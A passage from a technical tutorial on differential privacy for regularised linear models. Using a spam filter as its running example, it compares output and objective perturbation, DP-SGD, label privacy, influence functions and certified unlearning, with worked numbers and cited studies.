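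$$e^{-\beta\|b\|}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda n\varepsilon}{2},$$

and publishes $w_S + b$.

To see why this gives $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, take any vector $v$ that the algorithm might publish. Training on $S$ produces $v$ if the noise equals $v - w_S$, and training on $S'$ produces it if the noise equals $v - w_{S'}$. The ratio of the two densities is

$$e^{\beta\left(\|v-w_{S'}\| - \|v-w_S\|\right)} \le e^{\beta\|w_S-w_{S'}\|} \le e^{\beta\cdot 2/(\lambda n)} = e^{\varepsilon}.$$

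The first step uses the triangle inequality and the second uses the movement bound. The ratio is at most $e^\varepsilon$ at every point $v$, so the ratio of the two probabilities of any set of outputs is also at most $e^\varepsilon$.

The noise has a uniformly random direction, and its length follows a gamma distribution with mean $d/\beta$, which is $d$ times the sensitivity divided by $\varepsilon$. For the spam filter at $\varepsilon = 1$, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the mean length is $50 \times 0.2 = 10$. This is substantial, since the trained vector has norm at most 37. The noise affects predictions less because a random direction in 50 dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to any given email's feature vector. For an email with norm 1, the change in score has a standard deviation of 1.43, so a shift of one standard deviation could lower a score of 3 to about 1.6.

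Two practical details can break the guarantee:

- **Inexact training.** If the solver only gets within $10^{-6}$ of the minimum objective value, the mean noise length has to rise from 10 to 14.5 to cover the larger movement bound.
- **Scaling the inputs.** Dividing all inputs by the largest norm in the training set leaks information about the email with that norm. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, divide each input by its own norm instead, which costs no privacy because no example affects another.

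### Gaussian noise

Allowing a small positive $\delta$ makes Gaussian noise possible. The classic rule, which Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*, take as their baseline, is to add independent noise to every parameter with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the sensitivity. With $\Delta = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this gives $\sigma = 0.97$ and a typical noise length of $\sigma\sqrt{d} = 6.9$. The classic rule is slightly wasteful. Solving for $\sigma$ with the exact Gaussian distribution function gives $3.73\,\Delta$, or 0.75, and a length of 5.3.

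The length of Gaussian noise grows with $\sqrt d$, while the mean length under the pure $\varepsilon$ guarantee grows with $d$. Under the classic rule, Gaussian noise is shorter once there are 24 or more parameters. With 5,000 parameters, its length is 69, compared with 1,000 under the pure $\varepsilon$ guarantee.

Liu and colleagues shorten the noise further by changing the distribution of its length. A Gaussian vector in $d$ dimensions almost always has a length near $\sigma\sqrt d$. They keep the random direction but draw the length from the absolute value of a single Gaussian variable, multiplied by a larger constant to preserve the guarantee. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$ they recommend their noise over the classic Gaussian rule from 14 dimensions upwards. Their private logistic regressions and support vector machines were more accurate than those with other noise, under the same or stricter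 guarantees.

None of these improvements reduces the sensitivity itself, because the linear loss attains the bound.

### Why privacy favours a larger λ

The mean noise length is proportional to $1/\lambda$, while the limit on the norm of the trained filter is proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$. As $\lambda$ decreases, the noise therefore grows faster than the limit. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, the mean noise length is 100, and no trained filter can have norm above about 118.

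The noise raises the expected loss, and we can add this increase to the earlier bound on excess risk. The noise has mean zero, and the second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the score is at most $1/4$, so the expected loss on any email rises by at most one eighth of the variance the noise adds to the score. This increase is at most $(d+1)\Delta^2/(8\varepsilon^2)$. The table uses the pure $\varepsilon$ guarantee with $\varepsilon = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$, $d = 50$ and a comparison vector of norm $B = 10$.

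| $\lambda$ | Mean noise length | Excess risk bound without noise | Added by noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 2.0 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.51 |
| 0.002 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.064 | 0.26 |
| 0.003 | 3.3 | 0.22 | 0.028 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0.52 |

Without noise, the best $\lambda$ is 0.002. Noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ raises it to about 0.0028 and the total modestly, from 0.20 to 0.24. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best $\lambda$ rises to about 0.01 and the total to 0.78, which is worse than the loss of 0.69 from a filter that ignores its input. Since the noise depends on $\lambda n\varepsilon$, ten times as many emails would bring the noise term at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to its value at $\varepsilon = 1$.

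### Choosing λ without leaking data

Engineers usually train with several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that this breaks the guarantee, because the chosen $\lambda$ depends on private emails and so reveals something about them. Choosing $\lambda$ on a public dataset from the same source avoids the problem, as does setting it from quantities that are already public, such as $n$ and a guess at $B$.

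When there is no public data, they give a private selection procedure. To compare $m$ candidate values, it splits the data into $m+1$ equal parts, trains one private model per candidate on a separate part, and counts the mistakes $z_i$ that each model $i$ makes on the last part. It then publishes model $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon z_i/2}$. Each email is in only one part, so the whole procedure is still $\varepsilon$-differentially private.

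The random choice adds few mistakes. With five candidates and $\varepsilon = 1$, there is a 95% probability that the chosen model makes at most 9.2 more mistakes than the best candidate on a held-out part of about 1,667 emails. Splitting the data does much more harm, because each model trains on only a sixth of it. This makes the model's sensitivity six times larger, and at $\lambda = 0.001$ the mean noise length rises from 10 to 60. For this filter, guessing $\lambda$ within a factor of two is better than tuning it this way.

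### When only the labels are private

Sometimes the inputs are public and only the labels are sensitive, as when a company knows which adverts it showed but must protect who clicked on them. Label differential privacy uses the same definition but counts two training sets as neighbours only if they differ in one label. For logistic regression, the bound on the model's movement is half as large for a label flip as for replacing a whole example, so the sensitivity is 0.1 and the noise halves. The noise then has a mean length of 5 at $\lambda = 0.001$ and 50 at $\lambda = 0.0001$.

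This saving assumes that one person controls one label. *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data*, by Hamm, Cao and Belkin, covers a setting where one participant can affect every label. Each of $M$ parties, such as phone owners, trains a classifier on its own private data. A trusted coordinator collects the classifiers, uses them to label a public set of unlabelled inputs, trains one global model on those labelled inputs, and adds noise to the model before publishing it. The guarantee protects a party's entire dataset, which is stronger than protecting a single example.

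If the public inputs are labelled by majority vote, one party can sometimes control every label. Suppose 1,001 parties vote and 1,000 of them split evenly on every email. The remaining party then decides every label. By reversing its votes, it can change the gradient of the average loss by 2 instead of $2/n$, so the sensitivity bound is $2/\lambda$, and adding public emails does not reduce it.

For the spam filter that bound is 2,000, which is vacuous because no two trained filters are more than 74.5 apart. A smaller bound would not make the method usable, because under logistic loss reversing every label turns $w_S$ into $-w_S$, which moves the model by twice its own length. Even noise scaled to 74.5 would have a mean length of about 3,700 at $\varepsilon = 1$.

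The paper's solution is to keep the vote count. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the parties vote for spam, the email's loss becomes

$$\alpha\,\ell(w; x, +1) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(w; x, -1).$$

One party can change $\alpha$ by at most $1/M$ on each email, so the gradient changes by at most $2/M$ and the sensitivity falls to $2/(M\lambda)$. The number of parties, $M$, replaces the number of examples in the bound. The paper's constant covers any loss with slope at most 1. For logistic loss, the slopes for the two labels always differ by exactly 1, so the sensitivity is at most $1/(M\lambda)$ and the noise could be half as large.

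In one experiment, 1,000 simulated users each had six samples of motion-sensor data for recognising six activities. A model trained on all the data without privacy reached about 90% accuracy, while users training alone averaged 47%. Without noise, majority voting reached 79% and vote fractions 76%. With noise, majority voting was already useless at $\varepsilon = 10$, whereas vote fractions beat training alone down to about $\varepsilon = 1$. In a network-intrusion task with 20,000 parties, vote fractions nearly matched the non-private model down to about $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

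### Noise in the objective

Output perturbation adds equally strong noise in every direction, including directions in which a small movement raises the loss a lot. Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed objective perturbation to avoid this. It adds a random linear term before training and publishes the minimiser of

$$F_S(w) + \frac1n\,b\cdot w.$$

The noise adds a linear term to the objective, which moves the model far only where the objective is flat. Where the data add curvature to that of the L2 penalty, the model moves less than $\|b\|/(\lambda n)$.

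The privacy proof starts from the published vector $v$ and finds the noise that must have produced it. Since the gradient of the tilted objective is zero at $v$, the noise must have been $b = -n\nabla F_S(v)$. Under the neighbouring dataset, it must have been a different vector, at a distance of at most 2 from $b$. If the noise has density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon'\|b\|/2}$, the densities at these two vectors differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon'}$.

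A second factor arises because the map from noise to model stretches volume by an amount that depends on the Hessian, and the two datasets have different Hessians. If the loss has curvature at most $c$ in the score, this factor is at most $(1 + c/(\lambda n))^2$. The algorithm pays for it by setting

$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon - 2\log\Big(1+\frac{c}{\lambda n}\Big).$$

For the spam filter, $c = 1/4$ and $\lambda n = 10$, so $\varepsilon'$ is 0.95 when $\varepsilon = 1$. If $\lambda$ is so small that $\varepsilon'$ would not be positive, the algorithm adds extra regularisation.

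Chaudhuri and colleagues compare the number of examples each method needs to come within a given excess loss of a reference classifier. For an excess loss of 0.1, a reference vector of norm 10, $d = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, with all constants and logarithms set to 1, non-private training needs 10,000 examples and output perturbation needs about 79,000. For objective perturbation, the largest privacy term is 5,000, which is below the 10,000 needed without privacy, so privacy does not raise the requirement. Their experiments on census and network-intrusion data also generally favoured objective perturbation.

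Objective perturbation and output perturbation are most similar when the penalty supplies most of the curvature. The linear loss has no curvature, so objective perturbation shifts the model by exactly $-b/(\lambda n)$, which makes it equivalent to output perturbation. Redberg and colleagues use this case to show that objective perturbation can never need less Gaussian noise than output perturbation for the same gradient sensitivity.

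### Objective perturbation when labels are private

Objective perturbation becomes simpler when only labels are private and the loss is logistic. Flipping a label leaves the Hessian unchanged, so the second factor in the proof equals 1. Adding noise to the mean operator $\mu$, which carries all the label information, is enough to protect the labels. Later steps use only the noisy $\mu$ and public inputs, so they cannot weaken the guarantee.

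The solver then doesn't need to reach the exact minimum, and the engineer can train at as many values of $\lambda$ as they like without further privacy loss, unless they use private held-out labels to choose between the results. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the noise shifts the gradient by 0.005 on average, so at $\lambda = 0.001$ it moves the filter by at most 5 on average. This worst case matches output perturbation, and the filter moves less when the data add curvature.

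### Current analyses

The original privacy proof for objective perturbation has since been corrected and improved. Redberg and colleagues found that published proofs had mishandled the dependence between the noise vector and the published model. The guarantee still holds for models whose loss depends on $w$ only through a score $w\cdot x$, but for other models it weakens as the number of parameters grows. Their tighter bound for Gaussian noise requires $\lambda n$ to exceed the curvature $c$. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (Dwork, Tankala and Zhang, 2024) extended this kind of analysis to any positive $\lambda$.

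In the newest analysis, *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, Watkins and Arora (2026) halve the Hessian's contribution to $\varepsilon$, from $2\log(1+c/(\lambda n))$ to $\log(1+c/(\lambda n))$, and remove the requirement to find the exact minimum, which no solver meets. Their algorithm draws Gaussian noise once, runs ordinary gradient descent on the tilted objective from a fixed starting point, and publishes the result after a set number of steps.

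In the limit of many steps, their formula gives the noise needed for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The table compares the resulting bounds on how much each method raises the penalised training objective on average. For output perturbation the bound is $\frac12\sigma^2(\frac14 + d\lambda)$, where $\sigma = 3.73\,\Delta$. For objective perturbation it is $d\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, where $\sigma$ is instead the noise in each coordinate of the gradient.

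| $\lambda$ | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0021 | 0.0015 |
| 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.016 |
| 0.0001 | 7.1 | 0.24 |

The advantage of objective perturbation grows from a factor of 1.4 to 30 as $\lambda$ falls, so the method reduces the conflict between privacy and accuracy but does not remove it.

This method can take many steps. With slightly more noise, enough for $\delta = 10^{-7}$, Watkins and Arora's condition requires about 13,900 passes over the spam filter's data. In their own example, with a million examples, 10,000 features and $\lambda = 0.01$, 1,319 passes are enough, and a finer calculation reduces this to 519.

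They also warn against reusing the noise vector to set the starting point. If the starting point is a positive multiple of the noise vector and the loss is linear, some step sizes cancel the noise out of the final model entirely, leaving no privacy.

Dwork and colleagues found an exception to the usual ranking in problems where the number of features is comparable to the number of examples and the usual bounds are uninformative. For many privacy levels, which method had the lower error depended on the ratio $r = d/n$. In a limiting case with squared loss and a vanishing penalty, objective perturbation multiplies the variance of its noise by $r^2/(1-r)^3$. This factor is 0.014 at $r = 0.1$, 2 at $r = 0.5$ and 810 at $r = 0.9$. The running example has $r = 0.005$, well inside the range where objective perturbation does best.

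All these methods assume a bounded gradient. *Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (2026) weakens that assumption by adding a random quadratic term instead of a linear one, so the noise controls the sensitivity through its curvature.

### Noisy gradient descent and current practice

At each training step, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length (the clipping threshold), sums the gradients over a batch, and adds Gaussian noise. The clipping threshold replaces $L$, so the method needs neither convexity nor a penalty. The standard accounting treats every intermediate model as public, and the privacy loss grows with the number of steps.

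For strongly convex losses the cost need not keep growing if only the final model is published. Watkins and Arora credit Chourasia and colleagues with proving in 2021 that, for smooth strongly convex losses, it levels off exponentially fast. The linear loss shows why. Each step with step size $\eta$ multiplies the current parameters by $q = 1 - \eta\lambda$, so the influence of past gradients fades. After $T$ steps, replacing one example has shifted the mean of the final model by at most $\frac{2L}{\lambda n}(1-q^T)$, and noise has accumulated around that mean. The squared ratio of shift to noise, which determines the privacy cost, is proportional to

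$$\frac{1-q^T}{1+q^T},$$

and never exceeds its limit. With $\eta\lambda = 0.004$, the limit equals the cost that standard accounting assigns to 499 steps, even if training runs for a million. The movement bound $2L/(\lambda n)$ thus reappears as the largest possible shift in the final model.

Redberg and colleagues reported at the start of 2024 that DP-SGD had become more popular than objective perturbation, but they argued that linear models don't need DP-SGD. It takes on the order of $n^2$ gradient evaluations to reach the best possible error bounds, while their version of objective perturbation takes on the order of $n\log n$. DP-SGD also needs a learning rate, and finding a good one on private data uses up some of the privacy budget. Engineers can tune the solver freely under objective perturbation because the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on which solver finds the minimum.

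They measured the effect on four datasets. The table shows test accuracy on two of them at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The task on the Adult dataset is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and always answering "no" is right about 75% of the time.

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | DP-SGD, ignoring the cost of tuning | Objective perturbation | DP-SGD, counting the cost of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
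| Adult | 0.1 | 81.6% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| Adult | 1 | 83.5% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Synthetic | 0.1 | 93.9% | 90.1% | 77.3% |
| Synthetic | 1 | 95.3% | 94.5% | 93.2% |

DP-SGD performs better only if its tuning uses none of the privacy budget, as it would with a suitable public dataset. The gap is largest at small $\varepsilon$, where tuning leaves even less of an already small budget for training.

Few practitioners therefore now scale all their noise to $2L/(\lambda n)$. Redberg and colleagues' algorithm still uses the $1/\lambda$ bound, but only for a small part of the noise. Its solver stops once the gradient of the tilted objective has norm at most $\tau$, so its output lies within $\tau/\lambda$ of the exact minimum. Gaussian noise scaled to a sensitivity of $2\tau/\lambda$ hides the remaining error. For the spam filter with $\tau = 10^{-6}$, that sensitivity is 0.002, a hundredth of the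 sensitivity for output perturbation.

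## Curvature from the data: why the regulariser alone overstates movement

The bound $2L/(\lambda n)$ includes only the curvature from the penalty. The training data add curvature too, so a label flip usually moves the spam filter much less than the worst case of 0.1. An exact formula for the movement gives the size of the difference.

### The exact displacement

In one dimension, the change in slope between two points equals the average second derivative between them times the distance. The same holds for vectors, with the Hessian as the second derivative. Let $g = \nabla F_{S'}(w_S)$ be the gradient that the change in the data creates at the old model. The gradient of $F_{S'}$ at the new model is zero, so

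$$-g = \bar H\,(w_{S'} - w_S), \qquad \bar H = \int_0^1 \nabla^2 F_{S'}\big(w_S + t\,(w_{S'} - w_S)\big)\,dt,$$

and therefore

$$w_{S'} - w_S = -\bar H^{-1} g.$$

The matrix $\bar H$ is the average Hessian along the straight line from the old model to the new one. For logistic loss it equals

$$\bar H = \lambda I + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \bar a_j\,x_jx_j^\top,$$

where $\bar a_j$ is the average of $p_j(1-p_j)$ along that line. The sum can only add curvature, so $\bar H$ has curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction. Replacing $\bar H$ with $\lambda I$ gives the familiar bound $\|g\|/\lambda$. This replacement loses nothing for the linear loss, which has no curvature, and little for other losses when the data add little curvature in the direction of $g$.

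### How much curvature the data add

Suppose each of the 50 features of an email is $+1/\sqrt{50}$ or $-1/\sqrt{50}$, independently and with equal probability. Every input has norm 1, and the inputs cover all 50 directions evenly, so the average of $x_jx_j^\top$ is close to $I/50$. If the scores are near 0, each $p_j(1-p_j)$ is near 0.25, and the data add curvature of about $0.25/50 = 0.005$ in every direction, while the penalty adds only 0.001. A label flip creates a gradient of norm $1/n = 0.0001$, so the model moves by about $0.0001/0.006 \approx 0.017$, a sixth of the 0.1 bound that the penalty alone gives.

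The table gives the approximate movement for one flip under two kinds of labels. Random labels keep the scores near 0. In the last column, the label always matches the sign of the first feature, so training puts nearly all the weight on that feature and the filter becomes confident.

| $\lambda$ | Bound, $1/(\lambda n)$ | Movement, random labels | Movement, predictable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0067 | 0.0069 |
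| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.21 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0.020 | 1.5 |

As the penalty weakens, the movement with random labels levels off at 0.02 while the bound keeps growing. With predictable labels the movement does not level off, because the filter's predictions become more confident and so add little curvature. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.89, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.095. At $\lambda = 0.00001$ the probability is 0.997 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.003.

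The gain also shrinks when few emails have inputs in a given direction. Suppose $m$ emails share one input of norm 1 that is perpendicular to all other inputs. The curvature in that direction is at most $\lambda + 0.25m/n$. If $m = 1$, flipping that email's label moves the model by about 0.098, almost the full bound. The data's curvature can match the penalty's only once $m$ reaches 40.

Most emails lie partly in well-covered directions and partly in thinly covered ones, and the thinly covered part causes most of the model's movement when a label changes. If 90% of an email's squared length lies in well-covered directions with curvature 0.006 and 10% in a direction that no other email covers, flipping its label moves the model by about 0.035, twice as far as if the email lay entirely in the well-covered directions.

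These estimates use the curvature at the old model, but they can be turned into a guarantee for a particular dataset. Suppose the new objective has curvature of at least $\kappa$ everywhere within distance $r$ of $w_S$. If $\|g\| < r\kappa$, the new minimum must lie within that distance, because the slope gained over a distance $r$ exceeds $\|g\|$ in every direction. The movement is then at most $\|g\|/\kappa$. With inputs of norm at most 1, moving the model by $r$ changes each $p_j(1-p_j)$ by a factor of at most $e^r$, so the curvature from the data shrinks by at most that factor. For the filter with random labels, $r = 0.02$ gives $\kappa = 0.0059$. Since $\|g\| = 0.0001$ is less than $r\kappa = 0.000118$, the flip moves the model by at most 0.017.

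### Influence functions and Newton steps

Evaluating the exact formula requires the new model, because $\bar H$ depends on it. An influence function replaces $\bar H$ with the Hessian $H$ of the old objective at the old model, and estimates the movement as $-H^{-1}g$. This is the first-order effect of a small change to the data. A Newton step instead uses the Hessian of the new objective at the old model, and is exact for squared loss, whose Hessian is the same at every $w$.

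The two estimates agree for a label flip under logistic loss, because the flip leaves the Hessian unchanged. They differ for a deletion, because deleting an example also removes its curvature. The influence function doesn't account for this, so it tends to underestimate the movement. In the running example with random labels, one email supplies about 0.4% of the curvature along its own input, so the underestimate is about 0.4%.

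The error is larger when there are as many features as examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, compared influence functions and Newton steps with full retraining on five logistic regression tasks, deleting between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. Influence functions typically underestimated the change, while Newton steps matched it closely. On a set of 1,800 dog and fish photographs with 2,048 features each, influence functions became accurate only under strong regularisation, because a large $\lambda$ makes the Hessian almost independent of which examples are present. Influence functions also underestimated the effect of removing mislabelled pictures that had been added to a dataset of trucks and cars.

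Their remedy divides each example's influence by $1-h$, where $h$ is the share of the curvature along the example's input that comes from the example itself. This keeps most of the convenience of influence functions, because the estimated effects of several deletions still add up, whereas estimates from Newton steps do not.

Proved guarantees for both estimates used to be far more pessimistic than such measurements. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, trace this to the assumption of a minimum curvature at every parameter vector. The earlier error bounds grow with the cube of the inverse of that curvature. They need curvature only near the Newton step, and they analyse logistic regression on Gaussian inputs when $k$ of $n$ examples leave at random. Up to logarithms, the Newton step has an average error of order $kd/n^2$,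 and the influence function differs from it by order

$$\frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}.$$

For one deletion with $n = 10{,}000$, $d = 50$ and all constants set to 1, these are about 0.07% and 0.5% of the movement.

### Certified unlearning and retain sensitivity

A company that must delete a customer's emails could retrain its filter without them, but retraining may be expensive. Certified unlearning is a cheaper update with a proof that the result is hard to tell from a retrained model. Let $U$ be the deleted examples, at most $m$ of them, and $R$ the $n$ examples that remain. The method satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if the following two output distributions satisfy the inequality of differential privacy in both directions, for every $R$ and $U$:

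- the output after training on $R$ and $U$ together and then deleting $U$,
- the output after training on $R$ alone and deleting nothing.

Both outputs include random noise, and the size of the noise depends on how far apart the models could be without it. There are three ways to measure that distance:

- **Global sensitivity** is the familiar maximum over all pairs of neighbouring datasets.
- **Local sensitivity** fixes one dataset and takes the largest deviation between it and any of its neighbours.
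- **Retain sensitivity** fixes $R$ and takes the largest deviation that adding up to $m$ examples to $R$ can cause.

*Less Noise, Same Certificate* introduces retain sensitivity and proves that noise scaled to it is enough for unlearning. The definition of unlearning only compares outputs that share the same retained data $R$. The company knows $R$ at deletion time, so the unlearned and retrained models get noise of the same size, and that noise only has to cover the distance between them.

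For regularised training, the gradient proof can rely on the strong convexity of the objective on $R$ alone, which gives a bound of

$$\frac{mL}{n\lambda_R},$$

where $\lambda_R$ is the smallest curvature of that objective in any direction at any permitted $w$, and $L$ here includes the penalty's gradient. The worst-case bound has $\lambda$ in place of $\lambda_R$, so the noise shrinks by a factor of $\lambda/\lambda_R$.

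For logistic regression, $\lambda_R$ depends heavily on which $w$ are permitted. The spam filter's parameters can have norm up to 37, and at a score of 37 the curvature is practically zero, so $\lambda_R$ is no better than $\lambda$. If training restricts $w$ to norm 1, as in some of the paper's experiments, $p(1-p)$ is at least 0.197 and $\lambda_R$ rises to about 0.005 for evenly spread emails.

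### The Newton-step method and the MNIST experiments

The noise can shrink further if the company first moves the model towards the retrained one. The Newton-step method of Sekhari and colleagues takes one Newton step on the retained data and then adds noise to cover the remaining error. If $M$ limits how fast the Hessian changes per unit of distance, that error is at most $M/(2\lambda_R)$ times the squared distance between the old model and the retrained one. The distance is at most $mL/(n\lambda_R)$, so the error is at most

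$$\frac{m^2L^2M}{2n^2\lambda_R^3}.$$

Using $\lambda_R$ instead of $\lambda$ therefore reduces the noise by a factor of $(\lambda/\lambda_R)^3$.

For logistic loss with inputs of norm at most 1, $M$ is about 0.096. In the running example with worst-case curvature, the bound on the remaining error for one deletion is about 0.5. This is larger than the bound on the whole movement, 0.104, so the certificate would require more noise after the Newton step than without it. If the retained emails kept the curvature at 0.006, the remaining error would be at most about 0.002.

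*Less Noise, Same Certificate* uses 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the task is to predict whether each digit is at most 4. The original pixels have almost no variation in some directions, so $\lambda_R$ barely exceeds $\lambda$. Randomly projecting the images to between 15 and 50 features reduces this problem. For each projection, the table combines the paper's reported smallest eigenvalue of $\frac1n X^\top X$ with $\lambda = 0.0001$ and a norm limit of 1.

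| Features | Smallest eigenvalue | $\lambda_R$ | $\lambda/\lambda_R$ | $(\lambda/\lambda_R)^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0251 | 0.0050 | 0.020 | 0.000008 |
| 20 | 0.0173 | 0.0035 | 0.029 | 0.00002 |
| 25 | 0.0126 | 0.0026 | 0.039 | 0.00006 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.00014 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With 50 features, perfectly even coverage would give an eigenvalue of 0.02. The real value is a hundred times smaller, so most of the gain from including the data's curvature disappears.

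At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, Newton unlearning with worst-case noise gave nearly random predictions for small $\lambda$. Small values of $\lambda$ often give the best test accuracy, so tuning tends to select them. With noise based on retain sensitivity instead, the method's accuracy approached that of retraining in the lower-dimensional projections. However, the retrained models used the same projected images, so the comparison leaves out any accuracy lost through projection.

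The paper also tested Descent-to-Delete, which takes gradient steps on the retained data before adding noise, and found the same pattern. With 50 features, squared loss and small $\lambda$, the method did not match the accuracy of retraining within 1,000 steps, even with noise based on retain sensitivity.

With retain sensitivity, the size of the noise depends on the retained data, so it may reveal something about them. As the paper points out, certified unlearning does not have to protect the people whose records remain.

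### Why differential privacy cannot simply measure the curvature

Differential privacy does protect those people, so the same shortcut doesn't work there. If the noise is scaled to the curvature of the private data, its size depends on that data and can reveal an example.

Suppose a filter is trained on 10,000 emails with squared loss and $\lambda = 0.0001$, and exactly one email has an input of norm 1 in a direction that no other email covers. That email adds $1/n = 0.0001$ to the curvature in that direction, for a total of 0.0002. Replacing it with an ordinary email lowers the curvature there to 0.0001, which doubles the typical length of noise scaled to the inverse of the smallest curvature. In 50 dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise rarely differs from its typical value by more than 30%, so if the noise is much longer than the trained vector, an attacker can tell from the length of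 the published vector whether the unusual email was in the training set.

Local sensitivity fails for the same reason. Two neighbouring datasets can have very different local sensitivities, and differential privacy has to hide which of the two the company used.

There are safe ways to benefit from the data's curvature:

- **Objective perturbation.** The solver shrinks the noise in curved directions, so nobody has to measure the curvature.
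- **Public inputs.** In linear regression the curvature depends only on the inputs, so public emails without labels can supply an estimate of it, as *Improved Analysis of Sparse Linear Regression in Local Differential Privacy Model* (2023) notes. *Enhancing Differentially Private Linear Regression via Public Second-Moment* (2025) uses public data to even out the directions before adding noise, because inverting a noisy curvature matrix is unstable.

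### An exception: ridge regression with private labels

Under label differential privacy the inputs are public, and the Hessian of ridge regression depends only on the inputs and $\lambda$. Every neighbouring dataset therefore has the same Hessian, and the company can use the exact sensitivity. From the closed form, changing the $i$th label by up to $D$ moves the model by at most $D\|Ax_i\|$, where $A = (X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}$. The sensitivity is

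$$D\,\max_i \|Ax_i\|.$$

Ratings between $-1$ and $1$ can change by at most $D = 2$. With evenly spread emails, $X^\top X = 200\,I$ and $n\lambda = 10$, so the sensitivity is $2/210$, or about 0.0095, compared with the worst-case bound of 0.2. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this reduces the typical length of the Gaussian noise from 5.3 to 0.25. The sensitivity also stays finite at $\lambda = 0$ if the inputs cover every direction. As before, $\lambda$ must not depend on the private data, which here are the labels.

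A single unusual email can undo this gain. If one email's input has norm 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, its $\|Ax_i\|$ is $1/11$ and the sensitivity returns to 0.18. Equal noise in every direction would then have a length of about 4.8.

The company can avoid this problem by adding Gaussian noise to $X^\top y$ and multiplying the result by $A$, which is public. This works because the labels affect the solution only through $X^\top y$, and changing one label moves that vector by at most 2. The noise in the published model is then large only in the direction of the unusual email, and has a typical length of about 0.7.

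*PRIMO* (Neel, 2023) applies this method to many regressions on the same inputs, such as predicting several traits from the same genetic data. Under label privacy, the algorithm uses the exact matrix $X^\top X$ and adds noise only to the products of inputs and labels. It then replaces the noisy products with the nearest values that some set of labels could have produced, which reduces the error when there are many regressions.

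An earlier version of the idea applies to Gaussian processes, a form of regression whose average predictions are linear in the labels, as in ridge regression. In *Differentially Private Regression with Gaussian Processes*, Smith, Álvarez and colleagues (2016) fix the test inputs in advance and compute how much each label can change each prediction. They then look for the smallest Gaussian noise that hides all these changes, a method they call cloaking. The noise is small where training data are dense, for the same reason that the data's curvature limits the model's movement.

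In one study, a model predicted the heights of 287 women from their ages while keeping the heights private. The typical error rose from 6.8 cm without privacy to 12.2 cm at $\varepsilon = 1$. The study's first method, which ignored how individual labels affect the predictions, added so much noise that it overwhelmed the heights even at $\varepsilon = 50$.

A second test used 4,900 private trip times to predict the duration of bicycle trips in New York. The lengthscale, which sets how far apart two trips can be and still affect each other's predictions, has a similar effect to $\lambda$.

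| Lengthscale (degrees) | Error without privacy | Error at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Error at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 314 s | 478 s | 1,868 s |
| 0.125 | 402 s | 437 s | 758 s |
| 0.781 | 490 s | 493 s | 525 s |

The shortest lengthscale is best without privacy and worst at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Both tests used $\delta = 0.01$, which is larger than $1/n$ in each case, so the guarantees are weaker than the values of $\varepsilon$ suggest. *Differentially Private Regression and Classification with Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2019) extends cloaking to sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise the training data with a smaller set of points.

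The exception does not cover logistic regression, because its Hessian depends on the trained model, which depends on the private labels. Adding noise to the mean operator $\mu$ still gives some of the same benefit.

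## Deleting an example and flipping its label: measured movement against the worst case

Most experiments that measure the effect of a single example delete it and retrain. Their results do not carry over directly to label flips, because a flip usually changes the sum of the training gradients much more. Suppose the spam filter classifies an email correctly with a margin (the score times the label) of 4. The filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.982, so the email's loss gradient has norm $0.018\|x\|$, and deleting the email changes the sum by that amount. Flipping the label changes the sum by $\|x\|$, about 55 times as much.

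### Deletion as a partial flip

Under logistic loss, deleting an email is equivalent to partly flipping its label. Let the label $q$ be a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the email is spam. The loss gradient is then $(p-q)\,x$, where $p$ is the filter's predicted probability. Suppose a filter trained without the email gives it probability $p_-$. Adding the email back with the label $q = p_-$ contributes a zero gradient at this filter, so the minimum stays where it is. As long as the total penalty $\frac{n\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ stays the same, deleting a spam email therefore has exactly the same effect as lowering its label from 1 to $p_-$, whereas a flip lowers it from 1 to 0.

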